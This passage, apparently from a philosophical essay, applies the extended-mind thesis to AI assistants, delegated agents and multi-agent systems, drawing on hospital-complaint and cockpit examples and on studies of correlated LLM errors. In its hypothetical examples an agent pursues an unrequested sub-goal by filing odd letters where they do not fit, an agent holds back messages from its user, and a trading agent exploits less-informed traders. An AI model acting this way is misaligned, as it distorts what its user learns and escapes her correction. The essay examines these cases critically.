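The quiz results matter to anyone who will have to explain the material without a phone. A defender of the extended mind might still say that the searchers made no mistake, because if looking something up counts as remembering it, people with a phone in their hand do know a great deal. But Clark himself excludes ordinary web searches from the extended mind.

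Technology may not be the main cause of people mistaking outside knowledge for their own. Lew and Flanagin (2024) ask whether it causes the mistake or just makes it easier. When people can't answer a question, they often feel that they know the answer and will recall it later. If they then see the answer on a screen, they may well conclude that they knew it all along. A friend who supplied the answer could produce the same impression, though a search engine supplies it faster.

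Text written by an AI system could make the mistake easier still. Adhikari (2026) argues in *Doom Researching* that a search engine points to information, while a chatbot turns it into fluent prose that resembles the user's own reasoning, so the user may mistake the clarity of the prose for their own understanding. The paper is conceptual, draws on the author's experience with a thesis, and has no data. In its simple model, perceived knowledge rises with each fluent, novel or reassuring answer and falls when the user discovers a gap. Actual knowledge rises when the user puts material together or tries to recall and explain it, and falls with offloading.

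The last part of the model seems too strong, since asking for a summary rarely erases what someone already knew. It is more plausible that offloading adds little knowledge. The paper's main prediction still follows from this weaker claim, and an experiment could test it. People who use AI without any structure should gain more in confidence than in knowledge, and the gap should shrink if they have to explain the material in their own words.

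### What an AI assistant stores and returns

None of the experiments described so far used an assistant that keeps notes from one conversation to the next. Such an assistant differs from a saved file in how it stores information and, even more, in how it returns it.

A conversation usually doesn't change the parameters of an assistant's language model, which are the numbers set during training. So anything the assistant "remembers" from last month has to reach the model as text, together with the new question. The model can write short notes during a conversation, such as "studies night-time hospital incidents", which the software adds to later conversations. The software can also store whole documents or conversations, search them for passages related to the question, and add only those passages.

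*ChatGPT, extended* applies the second technique, retrieval-augmented generation, to the works of Andy Clark to produce "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions about the extended mind without further training on the subject. The paper also discusses whether Digital Andy is an extended system, since it depends on a store outside the model. If it is, the model corresponds to Otto and Clark's works correspond to his notebook.

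In the last step, the model composes an answer from the notes or passages it has received, the wording of the question, and whatever it learned in training. Otto's notebook has no such step, because he reads the words he wrote.

Suppose that in March the night-shift researcher defined a night-time incident as one that began after 22:00, or after 20:00 on wards with twelve-hour shifts. The assistant stored this as "night = after 22:00". In April the researcher added that incidents in the car park don't count. When the researcher asks for the definition in June, the assistant's search finds the March note but misses the April one, which mentions neither "night" nor "definition". The assistant replies that a night-time incident is one between 22:00 and 06:00. It lost the exception for long shifts when it rewrote the decision as a note, and it left out the car park rule when it selected which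 notes to use. The model added the 06:00 end time, which was never stored, because nights usually end around then.

Otto's notebook can also be incomplete or wrong, but he can see where a page is missing or where he crossed something out. The assistant's reply doesn't show which parts came from the researcher and which came from the model.

*Enacting Media* (Fingerhut, 2021) discusses the term "exogram" for a record outside the body, by analogy with "engram", a memory trace in the brain. An assistant's memory lacks some of the reliability that makes exograms useful, because it blends and shortens what it stores and fills gaps with what is typical, much as human memory does. But an assistant might also revise the note about the café if the museum moved, which could answer Farkas's complaint about Otto's notebook.

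This strengthens the argument from parity, because the store now works more like Inga's memory, but it weakens the argument from complementarity, because the main benefit of writing something on paper was that it would stay the same.

### The notebook conditions applied to an assistant

How fully the assistant meets the four conditions depends on the user and the setup. Constant use is the easiest to meet, at least for work done within the assistant. If the software adds its notes to every conversation, they affect the answers even when the researcher doesn't think to consult them. But a researcher who defines "night-time incident" from memory in a meeting isn't using the notes, whereas Otto would have opened his notebook.

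As for easy access, typing a question takes less effort than leafing through a notebook. But the researcher gets an answer about the notes rather than the notes themselves, and whether it includes the relevant note can depend on how they phrase the question. If the product also lets them open the list of stored notes, and they use it, they have the kind of access Otto has.

People can meet the condition of automatic endorsement just by being careless. The students in Stone and Storm's second experiment stopped relying on an unreliable store, but they saw an error message each time it failed. An assistant gives no such signal when it returns a slightly wrong definition, so the researcher could go on accepting its answers for months. On the extended view, this trust would count in favour of the notes being part of the researcher's mind.

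The researcher consciously accepted the notes they dictated or approved, so those notes meet the criterion of past endorsement. Notes the assistant wrote without the researcher seeing them do not meet it, even when they are accurate, and the six o'clock limit plainly fails too. The shortened March definition is harder to classify, since the researcher accepted something close to it but would have rejected the version without the exception.

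If past endorsement is not required, as in Clark's later version, the notes the researcher never saw would count as part of the researcher's beliefs. The generated answers would not obviously count. Otto's notebook entry existed before he looked it up, so it could be part of a belief he already had, but the assistant's answer did not exist until the researcher asked, and a differently worded question might have produced another one.

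One could reply that Inga's memory may not contain a sentence about 53rd Street either, and that her brain also reconstructs the address when she needs it. If so, it counts as a belief because she comes up with the same street however someone asks. An assistant could pass the same test if the researcher asked it for the definition in ten different ways and the answers agreed. The case for calling the definition the researcher's standing belief would then be about as good as the case for Inga's in this respect. If the answers vary, there is no single definition that the researcher could have believed before asking.

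Transactive memory may describe the arrangement better, because it doesn't require the researcher to have believed the answer in advance. It does require a good directory, which is the researcher's knowledge of what the assistant can be relied on to remember. Couples build such directories over years, and it helps that a spouse will sometimes say "I have no idea". It is much harder to learn what an assistant remembers reliably if it answers every question with the same fluency.

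A variant of Stone and Storm's second experiment could show how much this matters. The saved file would open normally but with one word changed, instead of producing an error message. If students still learned the second list as well as before, they would be relying on a file that no longer matched what they had saved.

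## Whether a delegated agent extends a mind or works beside it

We can compare an assistant's notes with Otto's notebook because both store information. An agent that takes on a whole task is harder to classify. It reads material that its user never sees, makes choices, and returns a finding that is new to everyone. One could call it a part of the user's thinking, a stand-in for the user, or a separate participant in the work.

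### One extended agent or two parties

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, introduced a notation for the difference. A is a person and E is something that helps the person think. If E is coupled to A so tightly that it serves as one of A's own mental resources, the two form one extended agent, written A[E]. If they work together as separate parties, they form a collective, written A+E. If E replaces A, the notation is A ← E.

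Their example is translation. Feeding a novel into a translation program and collecting the result is outsourcing, which they don't count as extension. Someone who regularly works through texts with an interactive version learns which sentences to leave to the program, notices where it tends to fail, and corrects what makes no sense. If this person knows a little of both languages, the result can be much better than either could produce alone. They classify this second use as A[E], even if the underlying software is much the same.

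They define an extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that enables or improves someone's thinking while coupled to them, and whose benefit disappears when it is removed. Losing it can leave the person worse off than before they had it, if their unaided skill has withered in the meantime. A drug that sharpens attention and a learned rule of thumb aren't extenders, because they work inside the head. An AI extender uses AI, so unlike a notebook, it does some of the cognitive processing itself.

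A shop owner whose bookkeeper resigns loses the benefit of the bookkeeping, so losing the benefit doesn't distinguish an extender from a helper. The definition therefore depends on coupling and on the extender's lack of autonomy, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call crucial because the arrangement would otherwise be a collaboration. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, agree that a person and an extender don't share agency, since only the whole they form is autonomous. Whether an agent counts as an extender or a collaborator affects who answers for the result and who owns it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold think A should own whatever the extended agent A[E] creates, while the members of the collaboration A+E would share ownership of what they create.

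This definition seems to exclude AI agents, because they choose some of their own steps. But the examples Hernández-Orallo and Vold give are less strict than their definition. Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow that a parent can extend a child, and that one partner in a very interdependent couple can extend the other, even though parents and partners are autonomous. They also suggest that future extenders might answer our emails and plan our days, which people now delegate to agents.

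A comparison of two taxis suggests that a system can choose steps and still be an extender, provided those steps go through the person before they take effect. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on, follows it without question while all seems well, and could hardly find her way without it. They treat the driver and the app as one coupled system. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton discuss driverless taxis, which would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action on the way. Both the driver and the passenger name a destination and leave the route to the system. But the app's instructions have no effect until the driver turns the wheel, and she can ignore them if she sees that a road is closed, whereas the driverless car turns by itself.

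### Twenty thousand complaints

Suppose a hospital has received 20,000 complaint letters in three years. The manager responsible for them gives them to an agent and writes, "Sort these by subject and tell me what is getting worse."

When she states the goal, she decides which letters to include, what she wants to know, and that she cares more about the subject of a complaint than about, say, the ward it came from. The agent has decided nothing yet. Her instruction clearly meets the condition of past endorsement, more so than anything else in the task, because she thought of it and wrote it down, as Otto did with the address.

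The manager's instruction leaves gaps, and Chai and Railton note that a user may find it difficult or impossible to fill all such gaps in advance. In their example, someone asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket for a particular evening. Without further prompting, the agent might check the listings, read reviews, take the person's tastes into account, and pay. In the complaints case, one man's letter begins with the forty minutes he spent looking for a parking space and ends with a nurse giving his wife the wrong dose of a drug. The agent files each letter under the first problem it mentions, so it files this one under parking. The manager would probably have wanted it under the most serious problem. She never endorsed the agent's rule, and she can't easily access it unless the agent records it somewhere she will look. If the agent had asked her, her answer would have become a rule she had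 endorsed.

The agent then chooses its steps. It reads 300 letters, draws up nine subjects from them, and assigns each of the 20,000 letters to a subject or to "other". The manager could have asked to approve this plan, but she spends the afternoon in meetings. The agent doesn't meet the condition of constant use, because Otto uses his notebook as part of what he is doing, whereas the manager isn't doing anything about complaints that the agent could be part of. She has handed over this work in one batch, like the translation of the novel.

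Someone also has to decide when the task is finished. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how current agents can evaluate their own progress and continue until they judge the task complete. After the first pass, 2,600 letters are under "other". The agent judges this to be too many, adds a tenth subject for lost property, sorts those letters again, and stops when 900 are left, because that is below 5%. The manager could have set a limit herself, but she didn't realize there would be one. None of the notebook conditions quite covers this stage, since Otto always decides for himself when he has read enough. Automatic endorsement comes closest, because the manager assumes the work is done when a report arrives.

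The report is a table of ten subjects and a sentence stating that complaints about communication have risen by a fifth. The agent chose what to include, and the manager decides whether to believe it. The report meets the condition of easy access because she can open it easily. It fails the condition of past endorsement because the finding is new to her. Whether she endorses it automatically is up to her. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI fail. It concludes that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it, not extending their mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense. It favors the idea of an AI extender, which doesn't require automatic endorsement.

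But suppose the manager checks a few rows of the table, accepts it, and opens it every time the hospital's board asks about complaints. Within a month, the report meets all four conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. The result of the sorting could then become one of her beliefs, even if the sorting took place outside her mind. But the figure she now believes for drug errors leaves out the man whose letter began with parking, and she doesn't know that it leaves anyone out.

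### The agent as an extension of its user

One argument for calling the agent an extension of the manager's mind is that all its goals derive from hers. It sorts letters because she wants them sorted, and it would have done something else if she had instructed it differently.

Clark still discusses AI in terms of extension. In 2025 he published a comment titled "Extending minds with generative AI" (cited in *Position*, 2026), and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that he, Smart and Clowes see a structural similarity between the extended mind and language models that retrieve documents from a store. But that similarity is about access to stored information, and we can infer little from it about a system that works alone for an afternoon.

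Derived goals are too common to show that the agent is part of the manager's mind. A clerk would also have sorted the letters because she wanted them sorted, and nobody would say that the clerk was part of her mind. A defender can answer that the clerk wants other things too, such as going home at five, while the agent has only the goals she gave it. That difference makes the agent less like a colleague, but no more a part of her mind.

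Ferreira, who works for the company Wyrde AI, classifies agents by whether someone holds a mandate over them, rather than by where their goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation that states what the agent may do on someone's behalf and that this person can revoke. An agent with a mandate is delegated, and any other agent is autonomous, even if a person originally gave it its goals. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but it explains well why the complaints agent acts *for* the manager. It also gives a reason to doubt that the agent is part of her. She can give a mandate to an agent or a clerk because they are separate from her, whereas nobody authorises their own memory to act on their behalf.

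### Whether agents have goals of their own

Even if the agent isn't part of the manager, it may not be a second party with goals of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things*, argue that systems built on language models have no such goals. They start with the example of a stop sign, which serves a purpose that belongs to the people who put it there. If an AI system used some initial rules and a huge amount of traffic data to work out where a city's signs should go, its layout would also serve purposes, but the system would still have acquired them from people.

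They argue that language models are in the same position. People wrote the training text for their own purposes, and further training keeps the output within what people expect and want. The resulting behaviour has the structure of purposeful behaviour, but nothing in the system has the purpose. They call this behaviour "purpose-structured" and reserve "purposeful" for behaviour like ours. On their view, such a system isn't an autonomous agent, so it can't be a true social partner.

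The best reply is that the agent had a sub-goal the manager did not share. She wanted the letters sorted, but she had never thought about keeping fewer than 5% of them under "other", so this was not something she wanted. Yet the agent worked towards it for part of the afternoon, and it shaped the result. Chai and Railton agree that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But they hold that this is enough for some degree of agency. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning from feedback and working without outside control, each of which comes in degrees. Even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has a little agency on this account.

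The two sides are partly talking about different things. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo ask whether anything matters to the system itself, and their argument gives some reason to think that nothing does. The 5% limit doesn't refute that, but it shows that the user may not know, or even be able to guess, what the system is aiming at from one hour to the next. This second point matters more for deciding between A[E] and A+E, since the manager can hardly count a search as her own thinking if she didn't know what the system was looking for.

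A sub-goal can also work against the goal it serves. The easiest way to get "other" below 5% is to file odd letters under subjects that don't quite fit them. But the manager had asked what was getting worse, and this filing could hide a new kind of problem at the hospital, which would probably show up first as a handful of odd letters.

### Proxies and collaborators

The psychologist Albert Bandura distinguished three ways in which people exercise agency. They can act on what they control themselves, pool their efforts with others, or use a proxy, which means getting someone with the resources, knowledge and means to act on their behalf. The complaints task fits the third well, because the manager got the agent to read 20,000 letters in an afternoon, which she couldn't have done herself. Bandura was writing about people, but his description doesn't require the proxy to have goals of its own,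 so it applies whether or not the agent has them.

The description fits less well when someone wants to understand something. If a proxy pays my electricity bill, the bill is paid. Likewise, if the manager needed a sorted file for the archive, the agent has delivered it. But if she wanted to understand why patients complain, a proxy can do only part of the job for her.

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous and undated draft, uses the term quite differently. It defines proxy agency as experiencing an AI system's actions as continuous with one's own will. The main example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades feel like her own, so she overrides none of them, even after the agent begins to exploit less informed traders. The draft's predictions are untested, but the example is still a good reason not to treat a feeling of authorship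 as evidence of extension. An agent that resembles its user closely enough will feel like part of her even while it does something she never chose.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) go furthest towards treating agents as participants in an inquiry. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals concerning knowledge, understanding and truth without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the information around it. They expect AI to move from assisting in inquiries that people lead to taking part independently, for example by designing and running experiments or reorganising archives. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether an AI system can have justified beliefs or reflect on them, but they set the question aside because the effects on people are the same either way.

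The complaints agent arguably meets this definition. It worked out without help what thousands of letters were about, and its table will influence what the board thinks. But the definition covers how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open whose goals they are, so it better supports calling the agent a separate participant than a collaborator with its own interests. A clerk who had read about the wrong dose might still be bothered by it a week later and mention it to the manager over lunch. The agent won't, because it runs only when something outside starts it, such as a request or a schedule, which Ferreira says is true of most current systems.

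Being separate doesn't make the agent subordinate either. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, compare working with a language model to being helped by other people, and add that the machine may have the role of an assistant "or that of a master". If the manager had spent the afternoon fetching files the agent requested, A+E would still be the right notation, even though she would have done more work for the agent than it did for her.

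### Between intending and extending

Barandiaran and Almendros also introduced the idea of "midtention", which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo later developed into an account of midtended cognition. It covers cases between intending, where what a person makes comes from within, and extending, where the person thinks by means of outside material. Suppose you are telling colleagues that Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too abstruse, and you can't think of the word "abstruse". A colleague suggests it, and you use it to finish your sentence. The opinion was yours, but the word came from someone else, and an AI system could have supplied it just as well.

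Midtended cognition occurs when a system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of having authored the result. Two loops must interlock, not merely run at the same time. In one, the person writes or draws, looks at the result and continues. In the other, the system generates each new piece from what is already there, including its own earlier output.

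Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify cases by width and depth. Width is how much context the system responds to, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interlock. The shallowest cases, which they call conversation, are exchanges of whole products or complete units such as paragraphs. Midtended cognition begins deeper, with single words or notes, and extends to movements that people make without noticing. Devices that act directly on the brain would be deeper still.

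By this standard, the complaints task was a very slow conversation. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also call it a conversation when someone asks an image generator for a picture and gets a finished one a few seconds later. So midtended cognition describes code completion and predictive writing much better than it describes delegation. A delegated task may still include some midtended cognition. If a system had completed the manager's phrases as she typed a definition of each subject, those definitions could have been midtended, but the sorting that followed would not have been.

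The sense of authorship is the weak part of the account. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust, laziness, or fear that their own work would be worse. A word that someone couldn't be bothered to replace can then count as theirs, as can the word they were searching for. They also describe a "smart" racket that adjusts the player's movements during a game. The player may feel completely at one with it, although it intervenes on a scale they are not fully aware of. This complicates the lesson of the two taxis, because the racket's adjustments go through the player's arm. It isn't enough for a system's choices to go through a person if the person has no chance to notice them.

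### Telling the cases apart

A useful way to test an arrangement is to compare it with a version of the task that is clearly A[E]. In that version, the manager reads the letters one at a time. Beside each letter, a program suggests a subject from a list she wrote, and she accepts or changes it. Her corrections affect later suggestions.

To assess autonomy, we can list the choices that could alter the result and identify which took effect before she had set a rule for them or could step in. The starting version has none. If the program files the obvious parking letters by itself, following her definition of parking, the case moves slightly towards A+E. It moves much further if the program also draws up the subjects, decides what to do with letters about two things, and sets the limit for "other". The amount of material matters less, since a spreadsheet that adds up 20,000 rows makes no such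 choices.

The test for feedback is what a correction would change. Clark and Chalmers's coupled systems depend on a "two-way interaction", a phrase that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes when it applies their view to AI systems. In the starting version, correcting letter 40 affects letter 41. If the manager can correct the agent only after letter 20,000, and the correction means running the whole task again, she is giving a new order to a separate party. Adding a pause every hundred letters would move the case back towards A[E], at least if she used the pauses to check the letters.

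Endorsement is the easiest condition to misjudge, because it depends on when she gave it and what she gave it to. If she accepted a rule beforehand, she can accept the results of applying it without much further thought, much as Otto accepts the address. A finding that rests on rules she has never seen is more like another person's testimony. If she weighs it as she would weigh the clerk's, the arrangement is A+E. If she passes it on to the board without weighing it, the agent has replaced her for that task (A ← E) rather than extended her. Automatic endorsement therefore counts towards A[E] only when it comes with past endorsement.

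The answers can conflict, as in Ferreira's example of a personal agent that accompanies its user all day under a standing mandate. Within a short time, the agent picks up a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It has to decide which to raise now and which to hold back. Going by feedback alone, this looks like A[E], since the two are in contact nearly all the time. But if the agent holds back the family messages, the user can't correct that decision because she doesn't know about them. For that decision, the arrangement is A+E despite the near-constant contact.

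## How one person divides thinking among many agents

The night-shift researcher uses ten agents, so someone or something has to divide the question, pass on the parts, and combine the answers. Comparing one person with one agent leaves out these tasks. Hutchins's approach to distributed cognition suits this case because we can use it to trace information through the system without deciding whose thinking each step is. Each time the information changes form, we can ask what the new form makes easier and what it hides.

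### The speeds in the cockpit

Hutchins developed the method by studying an MD-80 airliner coming in to land. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, so to fly slowly the pilots extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing and give it more lift. Each flap and slat setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the wing may suddenly stop producing enough lift, which is very dangerous near the ground. The pilots look up the speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing because they won't have time to do so when they need them.

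The fuel panel shows the plane's weight, for example 121,600 pounds. The pilot who isn't flying opens a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, finds the card for 122,000, and puts it where both pilots can see it. Each card lists the speeds for its weight, so the pilots look them up instead of calculating them. The weight is also printed on the card, so either pilot can compare it with the fuel panel a few inches away and notice if the card is the wrong one.

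The same pilot then reads the speeds aloud. Spoken numbers don't last, so the other pilot has to listen at that moment, but listening leaves the eyes free for the instruments. If the other pilot repeats the numbers back, the first pilot can catch a mistake.

Finally, each pilot slides small markers called speed bugs to those speeds on the edge of an airspeed dial. From then on, neither has to remember the speeds or even read them. When the needle gets close to the marker at 227 knots, it is time to extend the slats. Pilots also use one of the markers in a way the engineers hadn't planned. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target.

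Pilots can't tell from a marker where its setting came from. If they chose the wrong card, both dials will be wrong but will agree, so comparing the dials won't reveal the mistake. They can find it only by comparing the weight on the card with the fuel panel.

Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole remembers speeds because markers called speed bugs make the pilots' job easier, without improving the pilots' own memories.

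### Following a definition through ten agents

Suppose the researcher gives the question about night-time incidents to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, writes instructions for other agents, and merges their reports. The researcher's definition of a night-time incident still makes an exception for wards with twelve-hour shifts, because the night team there starts at 20:00.

The researcher types this definition into the request without the reason for it, so the orchestrator can copy the definition but can't tell why the exception matters. It writes ten instructions and shortens the definition to "after 22:00" in one of them. The agent that receives this instruction follows it correctly and reports that 31% of night-time incidents followed a handover. The other nine agents' figures include the early evening on the long-shift wards. The orchestrator averages all ten percentages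 into one figure, and its readers can't tell that one agent counted something different.

Like a speed bug, the merged percentage is easy to use but doesn't show what it was based on. A possible remedy is to keep the input next to the output, as the speed card does. If each page began with the exact instruction its agent received, the researcher could compare the ten pages and see that one instruction was shorter.

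*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), focuses on failures like this one, which arise from interactions between agents. Testing each of the ten agents separately would not have revealed this failure.

The comparison with the cockpit is imperfect because airlines set their procedures before the flight and nearly every crew follows them every time. An orchestrator works out its procedure while it runs. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) considers this the main difference between an agent and ordinary software. The orchestrator may divide the reports by date on Monday and by ward on Tuesday, so the researcher needs a new record of where each number came from after every run, whereas pilots can learn this once.

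### Yager's exocortex

Kevin Yager, who leads a nanomaterials group at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, has proposed a much more ambitious arrangement. In *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024), he describes a set of cooperating AI agents that would work as an external addition to one scientist's thinking. There would be six types:

- Autonomous experimentation agents run a series of measurements and choose each one in light of the results so far.
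- Experimental assistants turn a request in ordinary language into commands for an instrument.
- Data exploration agents sort, reformat and plot datasets.
- Knowledge mapping agents combine measurements, simulations and theory into a single model.
- Literature discovery agents search, rank and summarise papers.
- Autonomous ideation agents propose hypotheses and research plans and rank them.

The agents would send one another messages. An ideation agent might ask an experimental assistant to plan a test of an idea, and the assistant might ask a literature agent for a published value. In the simplest version, the scientist picks some agents and connects them with direct message queues. Yager thinks this wouldn't scale well. He proposes collecting all the messages in a central database, where software applies the user's rules to send each message back to the same agent for revision, start a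 new agent with it, pass it to one already running, or show it to the scientist.

Anyone can consult the central database later, just as both pilots can see a posted speed card. The rules matter more than their place in the design suggests. If a scientist asks to see only the five highest-ranked ideas, they exclude all the others before knowing what the ideas are.

Messages would be in plain text, so the scientist could read any of them and edit one before another agent acts on it. This is an advantage over systems that exchange numbers nobody can interpret, but people can't read text as fast as agents produce it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about five. If six agents wrote at that rate for an hour, their output would take roughly forty to fifty hours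 to read. Yager doesn't expect anyone to read it all, and even recommends deliberately wasteful searches in which agents produce, combine and rank many ideas and show the scientist only the best.

The number of possible connections also grows quickly. Six types of agent allow 36 kinds of message, counting those between agents of the same type, and twelve would allow 144. The number of possible workflows grows exponentially, at least doubling with each new type, because every existing combination can be used with or without the new one.

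Long workflows also accumulate errors, and Yager calls it a crucial open question whether such workflows can handle complex problems. If each step independently has a 2% chance of an uncorrected error, a thirty-step workflow has only a 55% chance of containing none. How much an error matters depends on the step. A scientist will easily reject a bad idea, but a subtle mistake in data analysis can spoil everything that relies on it.

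Yager describes three ways results could reach the scientist. The system can interrupt with an alert, wait for the scientist to look, or display information at the edge of the scientist's attention, where it might seem part of their own train of thought. He prefers the last for most purposes, and wants the agents' contributions to feel like spontaneous intuitions that the scientist can trust "but will also verify". These aims conflict, because people rarely ask where an intuition came from. They are more likely to check a message that names the agent and the papers it used.

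*Artificial Imagination*, by Kossman and Roedel, described the exocortex for the laboratory in 2025, when it was still a plan. Yager's group was designing one for Brookhaven's nanoscience centre, which already had robotic equipment and some autonomous experiments. The group had not decided whether the agents should have a chief, as in a company, or organise themselves. The proposal depends on how much independent judgement extra agents add and how well one person can keep track of several at once, and researchers have since measured both.

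### Why ten agents are not ten opinions

Suppose that, according to the merged report, eight of the ten agents identified handovers as the main cause of night-time incidents. The agents read different records, so a quirk in one batch wouldn't affect the others. But they all used the same language model and nearly the same instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent witnesses. If the model tends to treat any mention of a handover as a cause, all ten will overcount, because many night-time reports mention the handover at the start of the shift.

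Statisticians describe shared error with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. Suppose n agents each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has variance σ², a measure of how widely it scatters, and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n terms of σ², one for each agent, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

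σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More agents shrink only the second part, (1 − ρ)/n. The first part stays the same however many there are.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.19σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.109σ² | 0.505σ² |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1σ² | 0.5σ² |

When the correlation is 0.5, going from ten agents to a hundred costs ten times as much and reduces the variance from 0.55σ² to 0.505σ². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the same formula applies when each answer is either right or wrong. If each agent is right with probability p, then σ² is p(1 − p).

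Equivalently, the average of n agents with correlation ρ is only as steady as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents are equivalent to just under two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand are equivalent to about ten. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI systems that judge other systems' answers.

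This formula accounts only for random scatter, so it understates the error if all the agents are biased in the same direction. If each one overcounts handovers by ten percentage points on average, the average across a million agents will also be ten points too high.

For majority votes, however, correlation can be less harmful than the formula suggests. *Odds Law* shows that a large enough vote still gets the right answer if shared influences never make the agents more likely to be wrong than right. In that case, the influences only increase the number of agents needed. But suppose 15 questions out of 100 are worded so misleadingly that each agent is more likely than not to get them wrong. An enormous vote would get those 15 wrong and the other 85 right, and adding agents would only make the errors on the 15 more consistent.

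### How often language models make the same mistake

Using different models is a weaker remedy than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. For another 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

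When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. This was also true of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

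These percentages are not values of ρ, so we can't put them into the formula. Random guessing is also a lenient baseline, because some wrong answers are so tempting that two people who had never met might both choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline on a set of hard science questions. For each pair of models, it estimates how often all the other models' wrong answers to each question coincide, and tests whether the pair agrees more often than that. It links the remaining agreement to how similarly the two models were made.

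Shared errors make a majority vote less reliable, whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

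Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports a correlation that does fit the formula. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of a hundred human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The paper's figure for human annotators on the same material is 5.79.

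All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If the models had been independent, their unanimous answers would almost certainly have been correct. The panel scored 72.0% by voting, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 68% for the average member. Nobody knows which member is best before checking the answers, so voting helped someone who would otherwise have picked a model at random.

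Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the "errors" may therefore come from the models sharing a stricter or looser reading of the instructions, and a researcher might even prefer that reading. The models may then be more accurate than the result suggests, but not more independent, since nine models that read an instruction the same way provide only one reading.

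*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures come from a different study. Some of the correlation between the models must come from events that surprised everyone, which would affect human forecasters too.

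It would be a mistake to apply any of these numbers to another task or to newer models. But if more accurate models share more of their errors, better models will not remove the problem. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) warns that using a measure that rewards disagreement to choose a varied panel may favour weaker models, because accurate models agree partly when they are both right.

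As in the cockpit, a different source of information may be a better check than another opinion. Pilots learn little when two dials set from the same card agree, but they can discover from the fuel panel that the card was wrong. In the night-shift study, staff rotas could show when handovers took place, regardless of what the incident reports mention. If incidents cluster after those times, this would support the agents' finding better than having ten more agents read the same reports.

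### How many agents one person can supervise

An exocortex also assumes that one person can supervise many agents. Foster argues that overseeing agents is less a matter of giving commands than of deciding where to direct attention. Robotics researchers faced this problem earlier, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for it. Fan-out is their name for the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once:

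fan-out = (unattended time / interaction time) + 1

The unattended time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. The interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If an agent can work for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can run five, because giving 5 minutes to each of the other four exactly fills the 20 minutes that the first works alone. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the number falls to three.

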